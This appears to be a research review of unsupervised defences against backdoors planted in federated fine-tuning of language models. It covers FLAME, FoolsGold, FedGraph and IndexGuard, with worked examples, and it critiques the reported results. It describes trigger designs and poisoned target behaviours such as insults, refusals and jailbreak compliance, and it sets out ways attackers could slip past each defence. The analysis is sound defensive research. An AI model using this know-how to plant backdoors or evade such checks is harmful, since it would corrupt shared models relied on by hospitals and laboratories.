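# Unsupervised backdoor defences in federated language-model training: can they handle attacks they have not seen?

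## Federated fine-tuning, backdoors, and what an unsupervised defence may know

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations adapt one language model together without sharing their data. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its private data and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the changes and sends the result back for another round. Because the server never sees the data, a client can use examples that nobody else can inspect to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen word or phrase.

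Some backdoor defences learn from examples of known attacks. Unsupervised defences use no examples labelled as attacked or clean, and instead search for a pattern that their designers expect any backdoor to leave. This approach is attractive because attackers can invent new designs, but it is still an open question whether it can stop them.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" with mobile phones in mind, whose data is often too private or too bulky to collect. In their method the server holds a model with parameters θ and sends a copy to each of N clients. Client k then moves the parameters downhill on its own data:

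θₖ = θ − η∇Lₖ(θ)

Here Lₖ is the model's error on client k's data and η is the size of the step. A client usually takes several such steps before it replies. The server combines the replies in a weighted average:

θ(new) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Nθ_N, where the weights add up to 1

The weights are either equal or proportional to the size of each client's dataset. If Δₖ = θₖ − θ is client k's update, the same average can be written as θ(new) = θ + w₁Δ₁ + … + w_NΔ_N. With ten equally weighted clients, four attackers pushing in the same direction have 40% of the total weight. They can also enlarge their updates before sending them, because the formula doesn't limit update size. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose defence compares clients' updates with one another, simulates attackers that scale their updates by 1.2.

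Most clients cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*, point out, and even fine-tuning every parameter means sending billions of numbers back and forth each round. The usual remedy is low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021) introduced it as a way to leave each pretrained weight matrix W frozen and train a small correction beside it, so that a layer with input x computes

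h = Wx + BAx

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 32, B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one when training begins. Chen and colleagues use a 6.7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a rank-32 adapter with 16,777,216 parameters, a quarter of one per cent of the model's size.

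Clients therefore exchange A and B and nothing else, and a defence that runs on the server has only those matrices to inspect. (Averaging the Bs and the As separately does not give the average of the products BA, so the combined adapter only approximates the mean of what the clients learned.)

### Who trains language models this way

The clearest production case comes from the US nuclear-weapons laboratories. In December 2025 Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* described a prototype that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore had trained by exchanging and averaging weights without exchanging data. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the laboratories had moved the workflow to classified machines and used it to train models on proprietary data. It also describes a separate run in which four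 US supercomputers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks. The shared model did better than any model trained at a single site.

Medicine is at an earlier stage. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is funding four centres in 2026 to federate LoRA adapters for MedGemma, a medical language model, to match patients with clinical trials, according to its *Federated Learning* page. Fred Hutch (2026) reported that the Cancer AI Alliance is testing its own federated platform with eight projects and data from four cancer centres. One alliance project fine-tunes a language model on health records to predict later diagnoses and treatments, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025).

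Google uses federated learning for every production model that learns from user data in its Gboard keyboard, but Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that these models are small and that training large ones on phones strains current systems. So the federations that matter for large language models mostly consist of a few institutions that know each other and have signed agreements. This makes an openly hostile member less likely than among anonymous phones, but it does little to prevent a compromised machine inside one member or bad data that a member collected in good faith.

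### What a backdoor does

Suppose several clients are training a model to label film reviews as positive or negative. One of them takes half of its reviews, inserts the nonsense word "BadMagic" somewhere in each, and sets the label to "Negative". Once the server has averaged in enough of this client's updates, the shared model still labels a positive review correctly unless it contains "BadMagic", in which case the model labels it negative. The word is the trigger, and the false label is the target behaviour. The poison rate is the share of the client's training examples that carry the backdoor, which here is one half. Chen and colleagues use this trigger and poison rate in their experiments.

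The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target behaviour. It should be compared with how often the model behaves that way without the trigger. On an undefended Llama 2 model, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 73% for the "BadMagic" attack on sentiment labels, but the model gave the target answer 51% of the time without the trigger, which is unsurprising with only two possible answers. When the target behaviour was an insulting reply to an ordinary request, the rates were 71% with the trigger and 0% without it. The trigger therefore had a much larger effect in the second case, although the success rates were similar.

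*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers by level, from a single altered character through words and whole sentences to syntax, meaning and style. In one of its examples, the trigger is a question rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English. In another, the trigger is a topic, so any input on that topic gets the attacker's label. The survey counts triggers of syntax, meaning and style as stealthier, which makes sense because they add no foreign string to the text for anyone to find.

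For defences that accept or reject whole clients, two more measures matter: the detection rate, which is the share of malicious clients flagged, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest clients flagged. Neither means much alone, since a defence that flags every client detects every attacker. False alarms can also do harm. If four of ten clients are malicious and a defence removes three of the six honest ones but none of the malicious ones, the attackers' share of the average rises from 40% to 57%. Chen and colleagues report that older defences sometimes strengthened backdoors in this way.

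### Malicious clients and poisoned honest ones

In most of the literature, the attacker is a malicious client that controls its data, its training procedure and the update it sends, and can ignore the server's instructions. A defence has to run on the server or somewhere else beyond the client's reach, because the client could skip or falsify any check it ran on itself.

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a threat in which every client is honest. The attacker is a user or data supplier who slips poisoned examples into material that organisations collect for training, such as stored conversations or third-party datasets. This attacker is weaker than a malicious client because they cannot interfere with the training itself. But the poison may reach every client, leaving no clean group to compare suspicious clients with. Excluding clients would then discard mostly good data.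 However, honest clients will cooperate, and they can inspect their own examples one at a time, which a server that sees only updates cannot do.

A defence built for one of these threats should not be counted as a defence against the other. Zhao and colleagues accept this and propose running their method alongside a separate filter for malicious clients.

### What a defence may rely on

A defender who cannot see the trigger needs other information, such as a set of labelled attacks. PEFTGuard, for example, is a classifier trained on adapters labelled as clean or backdoored. Such a classifier may miss an attack unlike any in its training data.

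A server may also have trusted clean data. Even a small dataset known to be free of poison lets it compute what a sound update should look like, or check how the model behaves on familiar inputs. But in federated settings the server often has no such data, because organisations are not allowed to pool their sensitive data and public substitutes may be very different from it.

Many defences also need a bound on the number of attackers. Chen and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, which allows for at most one attacker in a federation of three laboratories.

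An unsupervised defence is left with an assumption about how backdoors appear in the updates, the gradients (the direction in which each training example moves the parameters), or the activations (the internal signals that an input produces). Chen and colleagues expect malicious clients' updates to be unusually similar to one another because those clients share a goal. Zhao and colleagues expect the gradients of poisoned examples to separate from those of clean examples after a frequency transform, because a rule that maps many different inputs to one output is simpler than ordinary language use and the model learns it faster.

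An unsupervised defence does without only the labelled attacks on this list. Chen and colleagues describe their defence as needing neither labelled attack data nor assumptions about specific backdoor strategies, but it still needs an honest majority and attackers who resemble each other. Zhao and colleagues' method needs no clean reference data and tolerates clients whose data is mostly poisoned, but it needs most of the data across the federation to be clean and every client to be honest. Each method relies on an assumption about attacks instead of knowledge of them. The assumption may well be better, since it can cover designs that nobody has tried yet, but it can also be false for some of them, and the defence has no labels that would reveal this.

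Labels can also enter a defence through tuning. Chen and colleagues chose a key similarity threshold because it gave a good balance between detection and false alarms in their experiments. Measuring those two rates requires knowing which clients were attackers, so they used labels to design a defence that runs without them. An attack therefore counts as unseen, in the strict sense, only if it played no part in building, tuning or choosing the defence.

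### Three meanings of "unseen"

Even under that rule, an attack can be new in very different ways. It may use a new trigger word, such as "cf" instead of "BadMagic". This could be almost no change for a defence that reads only parameter updates, because its input contains only whatever traces the word leaves in the weights. Switching from an inserted word to a writing style is a bigger change, because the cue is then spread over the whole input.

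An attack may instead have a new target behaviour. Flipping a label, insulting the user and refusing to answer all give the model a narrow output to learn. But a jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, and Chen and colleagues note that it has no specific target output, only a general tendency to comply. There is less reason to expect a defence that depends on many inputs leading to one output to work against it.

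The hardest case is a new attack method that targets the assumption the defence relies on. Malicious clients might plant different backdoors so that their updates no longer match, lower the poison rate until the signal fades, or learn how the defence works and train their updates to pass it. Testing a defence by replacing one inserted word with another gives almost no evidence about how it would handle these methods, although either kind of test could accurately be described as using an "unseen attack".

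### Similarity, clustering and uneven data

Many unsupervised defences share a small set of tools. Cosine similarity measures whether two updates point the same way:

cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

The numerator multiplies the updates entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The value ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. The updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1, although the second is twice as long. Chen and colleagues prefer direction to length because length varies for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as the amount of data a client has or its learning rate. Two random directions among 16.8 million parameters would typically have a similarity within a few ten-thousandths of zero, so 0.8 is very strong agreement. Real updates are not random, however, because all clients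 start each round from the same model, and honest clients with similar tasks can also agree strongly.

Clustering sorts items into groups by closeness, without labels. HDBSCAN, a density-based method that recurs in this field, can leave items ungrouped and doesn't require the number of groups in advance, unlike the simplest methods. It first finds each point's core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is large where points are sparse. It then sets the distance between two points to the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances, which pushes isolated points further away. Linking the points in order of increasing distance produces a tree of nested groups. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that reach a minimum size and persist over a wide range of distances, and leaves the remaining points unassigned, with the label −1.

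Clustering does not show which group is malicious, so the defender has to add a rule, usually that the majority is honest. Chen and colleagues build this rule into the settings by requiring a cluster to contain more than half of the clients (six out of ten), so at most one cluster can exist. Clients outside it get zero weight in the average.

Uneven data makes all of this harder, because an honest hospital with unusual patients may send an unusual update. Experimenters commonly simulate unevenness by dividing the data into categories and drawing each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter alpha controls how lopsided the mixes are. With five equally common categories, each makes up 20% of a client's data on average, but the standard deviation is about 33 percentage points at an alpha of 0.1 and less than 2 at an alpha of 100. The choice of categories matters as much as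 alpha. Chen and colleagues divide their text by length, whereas in the supercomputer run that Kotevska and colleagues describe, one site trained on chemical reactions and another on predicting the properties of molecules. Updates from honest sites may well differ more when the sites' data differ in subject than when they differ in document length.

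## Finding attackers by the similarity of their updates

A server that knows nothing about its clients' data can still compare their updates. Older defences of this kind look for clients whose updates differ from most others. FedGraph, which Chen and colleagues designed for language models, is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that malicious clients' updates are too similar to each other.

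### Attackers as outliers

In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) expected a strongly poisoned model to point in a different direction from the majority or to lie unusually far from the shared starting point. Their server measures the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients' models and runs HDBSCAN on these distances. The minimum cluster size is n/2 + 1 for n clients, and the server drops every client outside the resulting majority cluster. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median, averages the results and adds random noise in proportion to that median. Attackers who stay close to the majority should have an effect weak enough for a little noise to erase. In one test, 80 of 200 clients varied their poison rates to blend in, and none of the clients flagged by the clustering was malicious. The backdoor worked every time with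 clustering alone, but never when the server also shortened updates and added noise. On a next-word prediction model with about 20 million parameters, FLAME cut the success rate of a strong attack from 100% to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023), in *FreqFed*, kept the assumption of an honest majority but changed what the server compares. The server treats each client's weights like an image and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites them as a sum of low- and high-frequency waves. It keeps only the low-frequency coefficients, clusters the clients by the cosine distance between those coefficients, again with HDBSCAN, and averages the largest cluster. They expect a backdoor to leave a mark in the low frequencies because most of the energy in trained weights lies there and networks learn low-frequency patterns first.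 The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a low-frequency wave across them has no obvious meaning, although the order is the same for every client. Their tests included an attack that hides its backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. With a quarter of the clients malicious, FreqFed reduced this attack's success rate on next-word prediction from 100% to 0%. If half or more of the clients are malicious, the largest cluster may be made up of attackers.

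### Attackers who agree too much

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) had already proposed looking for clients whose updates agree. Its targets are sybils, fake clients controlled by one attacker. Because sybils share a goal, their updates should point the same way over many rounds, whereas the updates of honest clients with different data should diverge. The paper's defence, FoolsGold, adds up each client's updates over time and finds the other client whose total is most similar. The more similar the two totals are, the less weight the client gets, and a client whose total is nearly identical to another's gets almost none. FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority, and it held off 990 sybils in a federation with only ten honest clients.

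The rule needs honest clients to differ from one another, and it misses a lone attacker because no other attacker is sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues recommended a second defence for that case. The evidence on how different honest clients must be is mixed. In Fung and colleagues' own tests, FoolsGold worked even when honest clients drew on the same pool of images. But when Nguyen and colleagues tested it against a different attack, it worked only on Reddit comments, where each client's text came from different users. On image and network-traffic data, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time.

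In *G2uardFL*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2023) treated the search for malicious clients as a graph-clustering problem. They argued that raw weights are a poor basis for clustering, especially in text models, where many weights belong to word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words). Their server summarises each client in a few statistics, links clients by several kinds of similarity, and groups them with a neural network. It also keeps a running score of how consistently each client has fallen into the larger group. When a quarter of the clients were malicious, the defence reduced the attack success rate on an image task to 10.6%.

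FedGraph, which shares an author with that work, uses a much simpler graph and no memory of earlier rounds. It combines the assumption behind FoolsGold, that attackers send similar updates, with the majority rule from FLAME. These two ideas can conflict, as the worked example below shows.

### How FedGraph works

In each round, the server computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which takes 45 comparisons for ten clients. If a pair's similarity is above 0.8, the server links the two clients and uses the similarity as the link's weight.

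The server then replaces each update, with its 16.8 million numbers, by three numbers that describe the client's position in the graph.

- **Degree**, C_D(i), is the number of clients that have a link to client i.
- **Betweenness**, C_B(i) = Σ σₛₜ(i)/σₛₜ, measures how often client i lies between others. The sum runs over all pairs of other clients s and t. σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between them, and σₛₜ(i) is the number of those paths that pass through i.
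- **Closeness**, C_C(i) = 1/Σⱼ d(i, j), is high when client i is near the others. Here d(i, j) is the length of the shortest path from i to j.

Suppose three clients form a chain, with A linked to B and B linked to C, and every link has length 1. B has degree 2, and A and C have degree 1. The only path from A to C passes through B, so B has a betweenness of 1, and A and C have a betweenness of 0. B is one step from each of the others, so its closeness is 1/2, while A and C have a closeness of 1/3.

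Chen and colleagues call the three numbers a client's fingerprint and run HDBSCAN on the fingerprints. The minimum cluster size is n/2 + 1, as in FLAME. A second setting, min_samples, controls how dense a region must be to count as part of a cluster. They set it to 1, the most permissive value, because honest updates vary a lot. Clients inside the cluster receive weights in proportion to their membership score sᵢ, which measures how firmly a client belongs to it:

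wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N), with sᵢ = 0 for outliers

The clustering uses only fingerprints, so it can fail to distinguish two clients with unrelated updates if they occupy similar positions in the graph. This is the main difference between FedGraph and its predecessors.

The extra computation is modest. In a test with 50 clients, a round took 3.8 seconds with FedGraph and 3.1 seconds with plain averaging. Local training was unusually short in that test, at two steps per client, so the relative slowdown would normally be smaller.

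### A worked example with ten clients

Chen and colleagues report the fingerprints of ten clients, four malicious and six honest, for two backdoor patterns. The honest clients' updates are similar to each other for one pattern and scattered for the other. Each entry below gives degree, betweenness and closeness.

| Clients | Honest clients similar | Honest clients scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Four malicious | 3, 0, 0.33 to 0.36 | 3, 0, 0.34 |
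| Six honest | 5, 0, 0.64 to 0.67 | 0, 0, 0 |

These numbers are enough to reconstruct the graphs. A betweenness of zero for every client means that no client lies on a shortest path between two others, which can happen only if every linked group is fully linked. A fully linked group whose members have degree 3 contains four clients, and one whose members have degree 5 contains six. So the attackers form a fully linked group of four in both cases, while the honest clients form a fully linked group of six in one case and have no links in the other.

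The scattered case fits the idea of excessive agreement well. None of the six honest clients has a similarity above 0.8 with any other client, so they all have the fingerprint (0, 0, 0) and form a cluster, even though their updates don't resemble one another. The attackers' fingerprints lie about three units away. The four attackers are too few to form their own cluster, so the server gives them zero weight.

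When the honest clients are similar, however, each has five close matches and each attacker has only three. If similarity alone were the sign of an attack, the honest clients would look more suspicious than the attackers. FedGraph accepts the honest clients because there are six of them. In both cases, the outcome depends on which clients belong to the largest group of similar fingerprints, and FedGraph rejects the attackers because they are a minority.

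The method can therefore reject honest clients and accept attackers. If four honest hospitals had nearly identical patients and the other six clients were scattered, the hospitals would have the fingerprint (3, 0, 0.34) and the server would discard their updates. An attacker in the scattered case whose update matched nobody else's would have the fingerprint (0, 0, 0) and pass as honest, so attackers who act alone or plant different backdoors could escape detection.

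(The closeness values do not follow the printed formula. With links of length 1, an honest client in a group of six should have a closeness of 1/5, but the reported values are around 0.65. A common variant, which also takes into account how much of the graph a client can reach, would give 0.56 for the honest clients and 0.33 for the attackers. The discrepancy makes little difference here because the gap in degree, two or three units, is far larger than any gap in closeness.)

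### What the tests found

The main experiments used ten clients, all taking part in every round. Up to four were malicious and poisoned half of their data from the start. The honest data was moderately uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 (a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in each category's share). The models were Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters.

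Chen and colleagues ran five attacks, all with fixed strings as triggers. BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic", MTBA inserts any one of three words, and CTBA inserts all three. Sleeper puts "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt, and VPI puts "Discussing OpenAI" there. They combined each attack with each of four target behaviours: an insulting reply, a refusal, a wrong sentiment label and compliance with a harmful request (a jailbreak). With three models, this makes 60 combinations. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that produced the target behaviour, averaged over the five attacks and three models.

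| Target behaviour | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1.9 | 41.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 49.8 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Wrong sentiment | 39.9 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Jailbreak | 41.6 | 40.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

The evidence for FedGraph is clearest for insults and refusals. Without a defence, the trigger produced the target behaviour in almost half of the cases, and with FedGraph it rarely did. The sentiment results are also good, because the model gave the attacker's label only slightly more often with the trigger than without it.

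The jailbreak results are weak evidence that FedGraph can stop a concealed trigger. The undefended models complied with harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it, so the poisoned data had apparently made them more compliant in general instead of giving them a hidden behaviour. FedGraph still prevented most of this damage, which is valuable.

Some backdoors survived on Llama 2. When the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", the model still refused 15% of ordinary requests and complied with 21% of harmful ones. With "Discussing OpenAI", it refused 18% of ordinary requests. All three rates were 0% without the trigger.

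Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that the attack success rate under FedGraph is "below 10%", but it is above 10% in 20 of the 60 combinations in their full results. Fifteen of these are the sentiment results, where the model often gives the attacker's label anyway. Two more are jailbreaks on Mistral in which the trigger made little difference. The remaining three are the surviving backdoors on Llama 2, where the defence did fail.

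The detection figures come from a single combination of model and target behaviour, insults on Llama 2:

| Defence | Detection rate, average | False-alarm rate, average |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 15.9% (19.0% when recalculated) | 49.5% |
| FreqFed | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% |

The five individual rates for FLAME average 19.0%, and the published 15.9% results from leaving one of them out. FedGraph's detection rate ranged from 92.5% to 100% across the five attacks, and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 5%. These results are strong, but they are for insults on Llama 2, where FedGraph reduced every attack's success rate to 0%. The main results do not include detection rates for the combinations in which a backdoor survived, which would be more informative.

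Chen and colleagues also report that FedGraph preserves the model's ordinary abilities, but their numbers are odd. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A model that gave every token (a word or part of a word) the same probability of coming next would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is below 160,000 for all three models. The reported perplexity is 353 with FedGraph and 255,749 with no defence. The undefended model would have done worse than guessing at random, which is hard to reconcile with a working language model. Even 353 is very poor for a model of this size. FedGraph has the best score of the four methods compared, but these figures cannot show that it leaves a good model intact.

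### Why the older defences failed

FLAME detected 19% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 49.5% of honest ones. With four malicious and six honest clients, it therefore kept an average of 3.2 malicious and 3.0 honest clients, barely more than the minimum cluster size of six. This raised the attackers' share of the averaged update from 40% to 52%. The four attackers' updates were very similar, so they probably formed the densest part of the data. The cluster would then have grown around them and added just enough honest clients to reach the minimum size. That minimum was meant to guarantee an honest majority, but it would have helped the attackers. Against four of the five attacks, triggered insults on Llama 2 were more common with FLAME than with no defence.

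FedGraph avoids this problem when honest clients are scattered, because they all receive the same fingerprint and so form the densest group in the space of fingerprints.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of older defences largely to the huge number of parameters in language-model updates. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because FLAME had worked on a word-prediction model with about 20 million parameters, slightly more than the 16.8 million in the Llama 2 adapter. Chen and colleagues also tried compressing the updates with principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce many dimensions to a few, before running HDBSCAN. The attacks still succeeded between 25% and 78% of the time. They concluded that the compression had removed important structure. It may instead have preserved the structure too well, since it tends to keep similar updates close together and the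 attackers would have remained the densest group.

They also tried adding noise without clustering. Enough noise stopped all five attacks, but the model produced gibberish. FLAME's milder, adaptive noise left attack success rates between 47% and 87%. The noise that FLAME relies on to stop attackers its clustering misses was therefore not an effective fallback in this setting.

Other research suggests that screening clients can work for language models. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?*, tested several defences on BERT and GPT-2, two older and much smaller models. They concluded that defences that screen out suspicious clients neutralised most attacks and consistently did better than defences based on clipping or noise. They classed FLAME as a hybrid of the two approaches. Their findings are compatible with those of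 the FedGraph experiments, which used different models and attacks, but are a reason not to conclude from FLAME's poor results there that screening fails in general.

### Which parts of the fingerprint matter

Chen and colleagues tested the importance of each feature by removing it and remeasuring detection on the same task and model. The complete fingerprint had a detection rate of 95.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Without closeness the rates were 91.0% and 2.5%, and without degree they were 90.8% and 5.3%. Removing betweenness worsened both rates the most, to 84.5% and 7.3%, so they rank it as the most useful feature.

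This is surprising, because betweenness was zero for all ten clients in both printed examples and so could not help to tell them apart. Its contribution must come from other rounds, in which some groups are only partly linked. Chen and colleagues explain it by saying that attackers form a tight group while also acting as bridges between groups of honest clients. That may happen in some rounds, but the printed fingerprints contain no bridges. An honest client could also be a bridge, for example a hospital whose patients resemble those of two very different hospitals, and its high betweenness would then count against it.

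The ranking may be partly explained by overlap between degree and closeness. In a fully linked group, both rise with group size, so either can largely replace the other. Nothing else in the fingerprint can replace betweenness in this way, so it could rank first even if it made a difference in only a few rounds.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The paper gives the number of training rounds as 20 in one place and 10 in another. With four attackers, each detection rate from a single run would be based on 80 or 40 decisions, so one more missed attacker would lower it by 1.25 or 2.5 percentage points. Removing degree slightly improved detection for two of the five attacks. The 11-point drop without betweenness is large enough to take seriously, but the results don't reliably rank the other two features.

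### How much depends on the threshold

The threshold of 0.8 determines which links exist, and every later step depends on those links. Chen and colleagues varied it while keeping the task, the model and the five attacks the same:

| Similarity threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 95.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.85 | 94.5% | 2.7% |
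| 0.90 | 96.0% | 2.0% |

At low thresholds, more honest clients gain links, possibly including links to attackers, and the groups become harder to separate. From 0.80 upwards, the averages barely change, so the exact threshold in that range seems unimportant for these attacks. Results for individual attacks vary more with the threshold. For example, detection of Sleeper was 97.5% at 0.70, 80% at 0.75 and 92.5% at 0.80.

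Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. At a threshold of 1, no client would have any links, all ten fingerprints would be identical and the server would accept every client. The high detection rate at 0.90 suggests that the attackers' updates usually had a similarity above 0.90, which is plausible if they shared the same trigger, target behaviour and poison rate. If the attackers were less uniform, their similarity could fall below a much lower threshold.

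Raising the clustering setting min_samples from 1 to 2 made almost no difference, but at 4 the average detection rate was 89.5% and the false-alarm rate was 5.3%. At that setting, "Discussing OpenAI" triggered an insult 26% of the time, compared with 0% at the original setting.

These tests reused the five attacks from the main experiments, so they show only that FedGraph tolerates small changes to its settings when the attacks stay the same, not that 0.8 would suit an unseen attack. The worked example gives some reason for caution, since all the honest clients were above the threshold with one backdoor pattern and none were with the other. A federation with a different task, learning rate or amount of local training might need another value, and would have no labelled attackers to help it choose one.

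## Screening clients when the server cannot read their updates

FLAME, FoolsGold and FedGraph all compare one client's update with another's, so they need a server that can read every update. Many federations prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. IndexGuard (ICML 2026) tries to find attackers in such federations by having each client report only which adapter parameters changed most.

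### Why federations hide updates

An update can reveal the data that produced it. *SOMP* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct training text from gradients that combine several examples. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) presents an attack on LoRA in which a malicious server sends clients a tampered model and adapter so that their private data can be recovered from their gradients.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) points out that the server can train the model without seeing individual updates, because an average requires only their sum. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a protocol in which every pair of clients agrees on random masks that add up to zero. Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 5, 2 and −1 for one parameter. A and B agree on 7, which A adds and B subtracts.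 A and C agree on 3, which A adds and C subtracts. B and C agree on 4, which C adds and B subtracts. The server receives 15, −9 and 0, which add up to 6, the correct total. Real protocols draw the masks at random from a fixed range of integers and wrap around at its end, so a single masked value reveals nothing about the original.

Secure aggregation masks malicious updates as well as honest ones. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) concluded that nobody can detect anomalies in individual updates under secure aggregation unless the protocol includes the detection. FedGraph, by Chen and colleagues, builds its graph from the updates, so it could not compute any similarities. This limitation is serious because secure aggregation is widely adopted, according to *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026).

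Several protocols check clients' updates while limiting who can see them. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets the server see the summed updates of small random subgroups and look for abnormal sums. But if 6 of 30 clients are malicious, a random subgroup of five has a 70% chance of containing at least one of them, so rejecting every affected subgroup would discard most of the honest updates. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) has clients prove that their hidden updates stay within a size limit. This stops attackers from enlarging their updates, but a backdoored update of normal size still passes. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) filters updates by cosine similarity and lets outsiders verify the filtering without seeing the updates. The aggregator still has to work with the updates themselves, so the method does not hide them from the server.

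### How IndexGuard works

*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) separates screening from averaging. Clients openly send a small amount of information for screening, and only clients that pass take part in secure aggregation.

The method monitors LoRA adapters on two weight matrices, called query and value, in each attention layer (the part of a language model that combines information from different words). After local training, each client measures how far every adapter parameter has moved, ignoring the direction. It sends the server the positions of the K parameters that moved furthest, but not the distances. For clients i and j with reports Sᵢ and Sⱼ, the server computes

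overlap(i, j) = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / K

The overlap is 1 if the reports are identical and 0 if they have no position in common.

The server then uses hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups until a chosen number remains, by default two. A group's cohesion is the average overlap between its members. The server rejects a group if it is not the largest, its cohesion is at least 0.05 above the median cohesion of all groups, and it has at most 0.7 times as many members as the largest group. The size limit is meant to protect large groups of honest clients with similar data, but it would also let through a minority of 13 attackers in a federation of 30.

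A short calibration sets K before training. Dogani and colleagues do not state its value, but their reported transmission times exactly match a K of 10% of the monitored parameters. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, that is 229,376 of 2,293,760 positions. At this K, two clients that picked positions at random would have an overlap of about 0.1. Preparing and sending the reports adds about one second to a round of 817 seconds.

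The positions may reveal something about a client's data. Dogani and colleagues refer this question to an appendix that contains only a heading. They do propose that clients hash each position together with a secret that they share and change every round. The overlaps stay the same, but the server cannot tell which positions the hashes stand for. However, if one client gives the server the secret, the server can hash every possible position and decode all the reports.

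### An overlap example

Suppose an adapter has 12 parameters and K is 4. Four honest clients and two attackers send these reports:

| Client | Reported positions |
|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Honest 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Honest 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Honest 4 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Attacker 1 | 1, 9, 10, 11 |
| Attacker 2 | 2, 9, 10, 11 |

Any two honest clients have two positions in common, which gives an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5. The attackers have three in common, so their overlap is 0.75. The average overlap between an honest client and an attacker is 0.19, so clustering puts the attackers in a separate group. The median of the two groups' cohesion values is 0.625, and the cutoff is 0.675. The server rejects the attackers because their cohesion of 0.75 is above the cutoff.

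If the backdoor had caused the two attackers' reports to share only positions 9 and 10, their overlap would have been 0.5, the same as for the honest clients. The cutoff would have been 0.55, so the server would have accepted both attackers.

Real differences can be much smaller than in this example. Dogani and colleagues report the overlaps for one federation of 21 honest clients and 9 attackers, whose trigger was a biblical writing style. The average overlap was 0.33 among attackers, 0.29 among honest clients and 0.24 between the two groups. These values are far enough apart for clustering to find the groups, but the cutoff would be (0.33 + 0.29)/2 + 0.05 = 0.36, so the rejection rule with its published settings would accept the attackers. When there are only two groups, the rule rejects the smaller one only if its average overlap is 0.10 higher than the larger one's, and here the difference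 is 0.04. Either the experiments used other settings in some cases, or the differences in other federations were larger.

### When attackers stand out

Dogani and colleagues also derive a condition under which attackers with a shared trigger will be more cohesive than honest clients. They assume that the backdoor leaves an imprint, a set of K_T positions that it moves far enough to appear in the attackers' reports. The condition is

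(1 − 2δ_A) · K_T/K > ρ_B + 2δ_B

Here K_T/K is the share of a report that the imprint fills, and ρ_B is the average overlap between honest clients without random noise. δ_A is the probability that an attacker's report misses part of the imprint, and δ_B is the probability that noise changes an honest client's report. In words, the imprint must fill more of the report than honest clients would have in common anyway, with some allowance for noise.

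The left side is a lower bound on the attackers' overlap. With probability at least 1 − 2δ_A, two attackers both report the whole imprint and so share at least K_T positions. The right side is an upper bound on the overlap between honest clients. In the small example, with no noise, the condition is 3/4 > 1/2. In the federation of 30, the imprint would have to fill more than about 29% of each report, or roughly 65,000 positions, to meet the condition.

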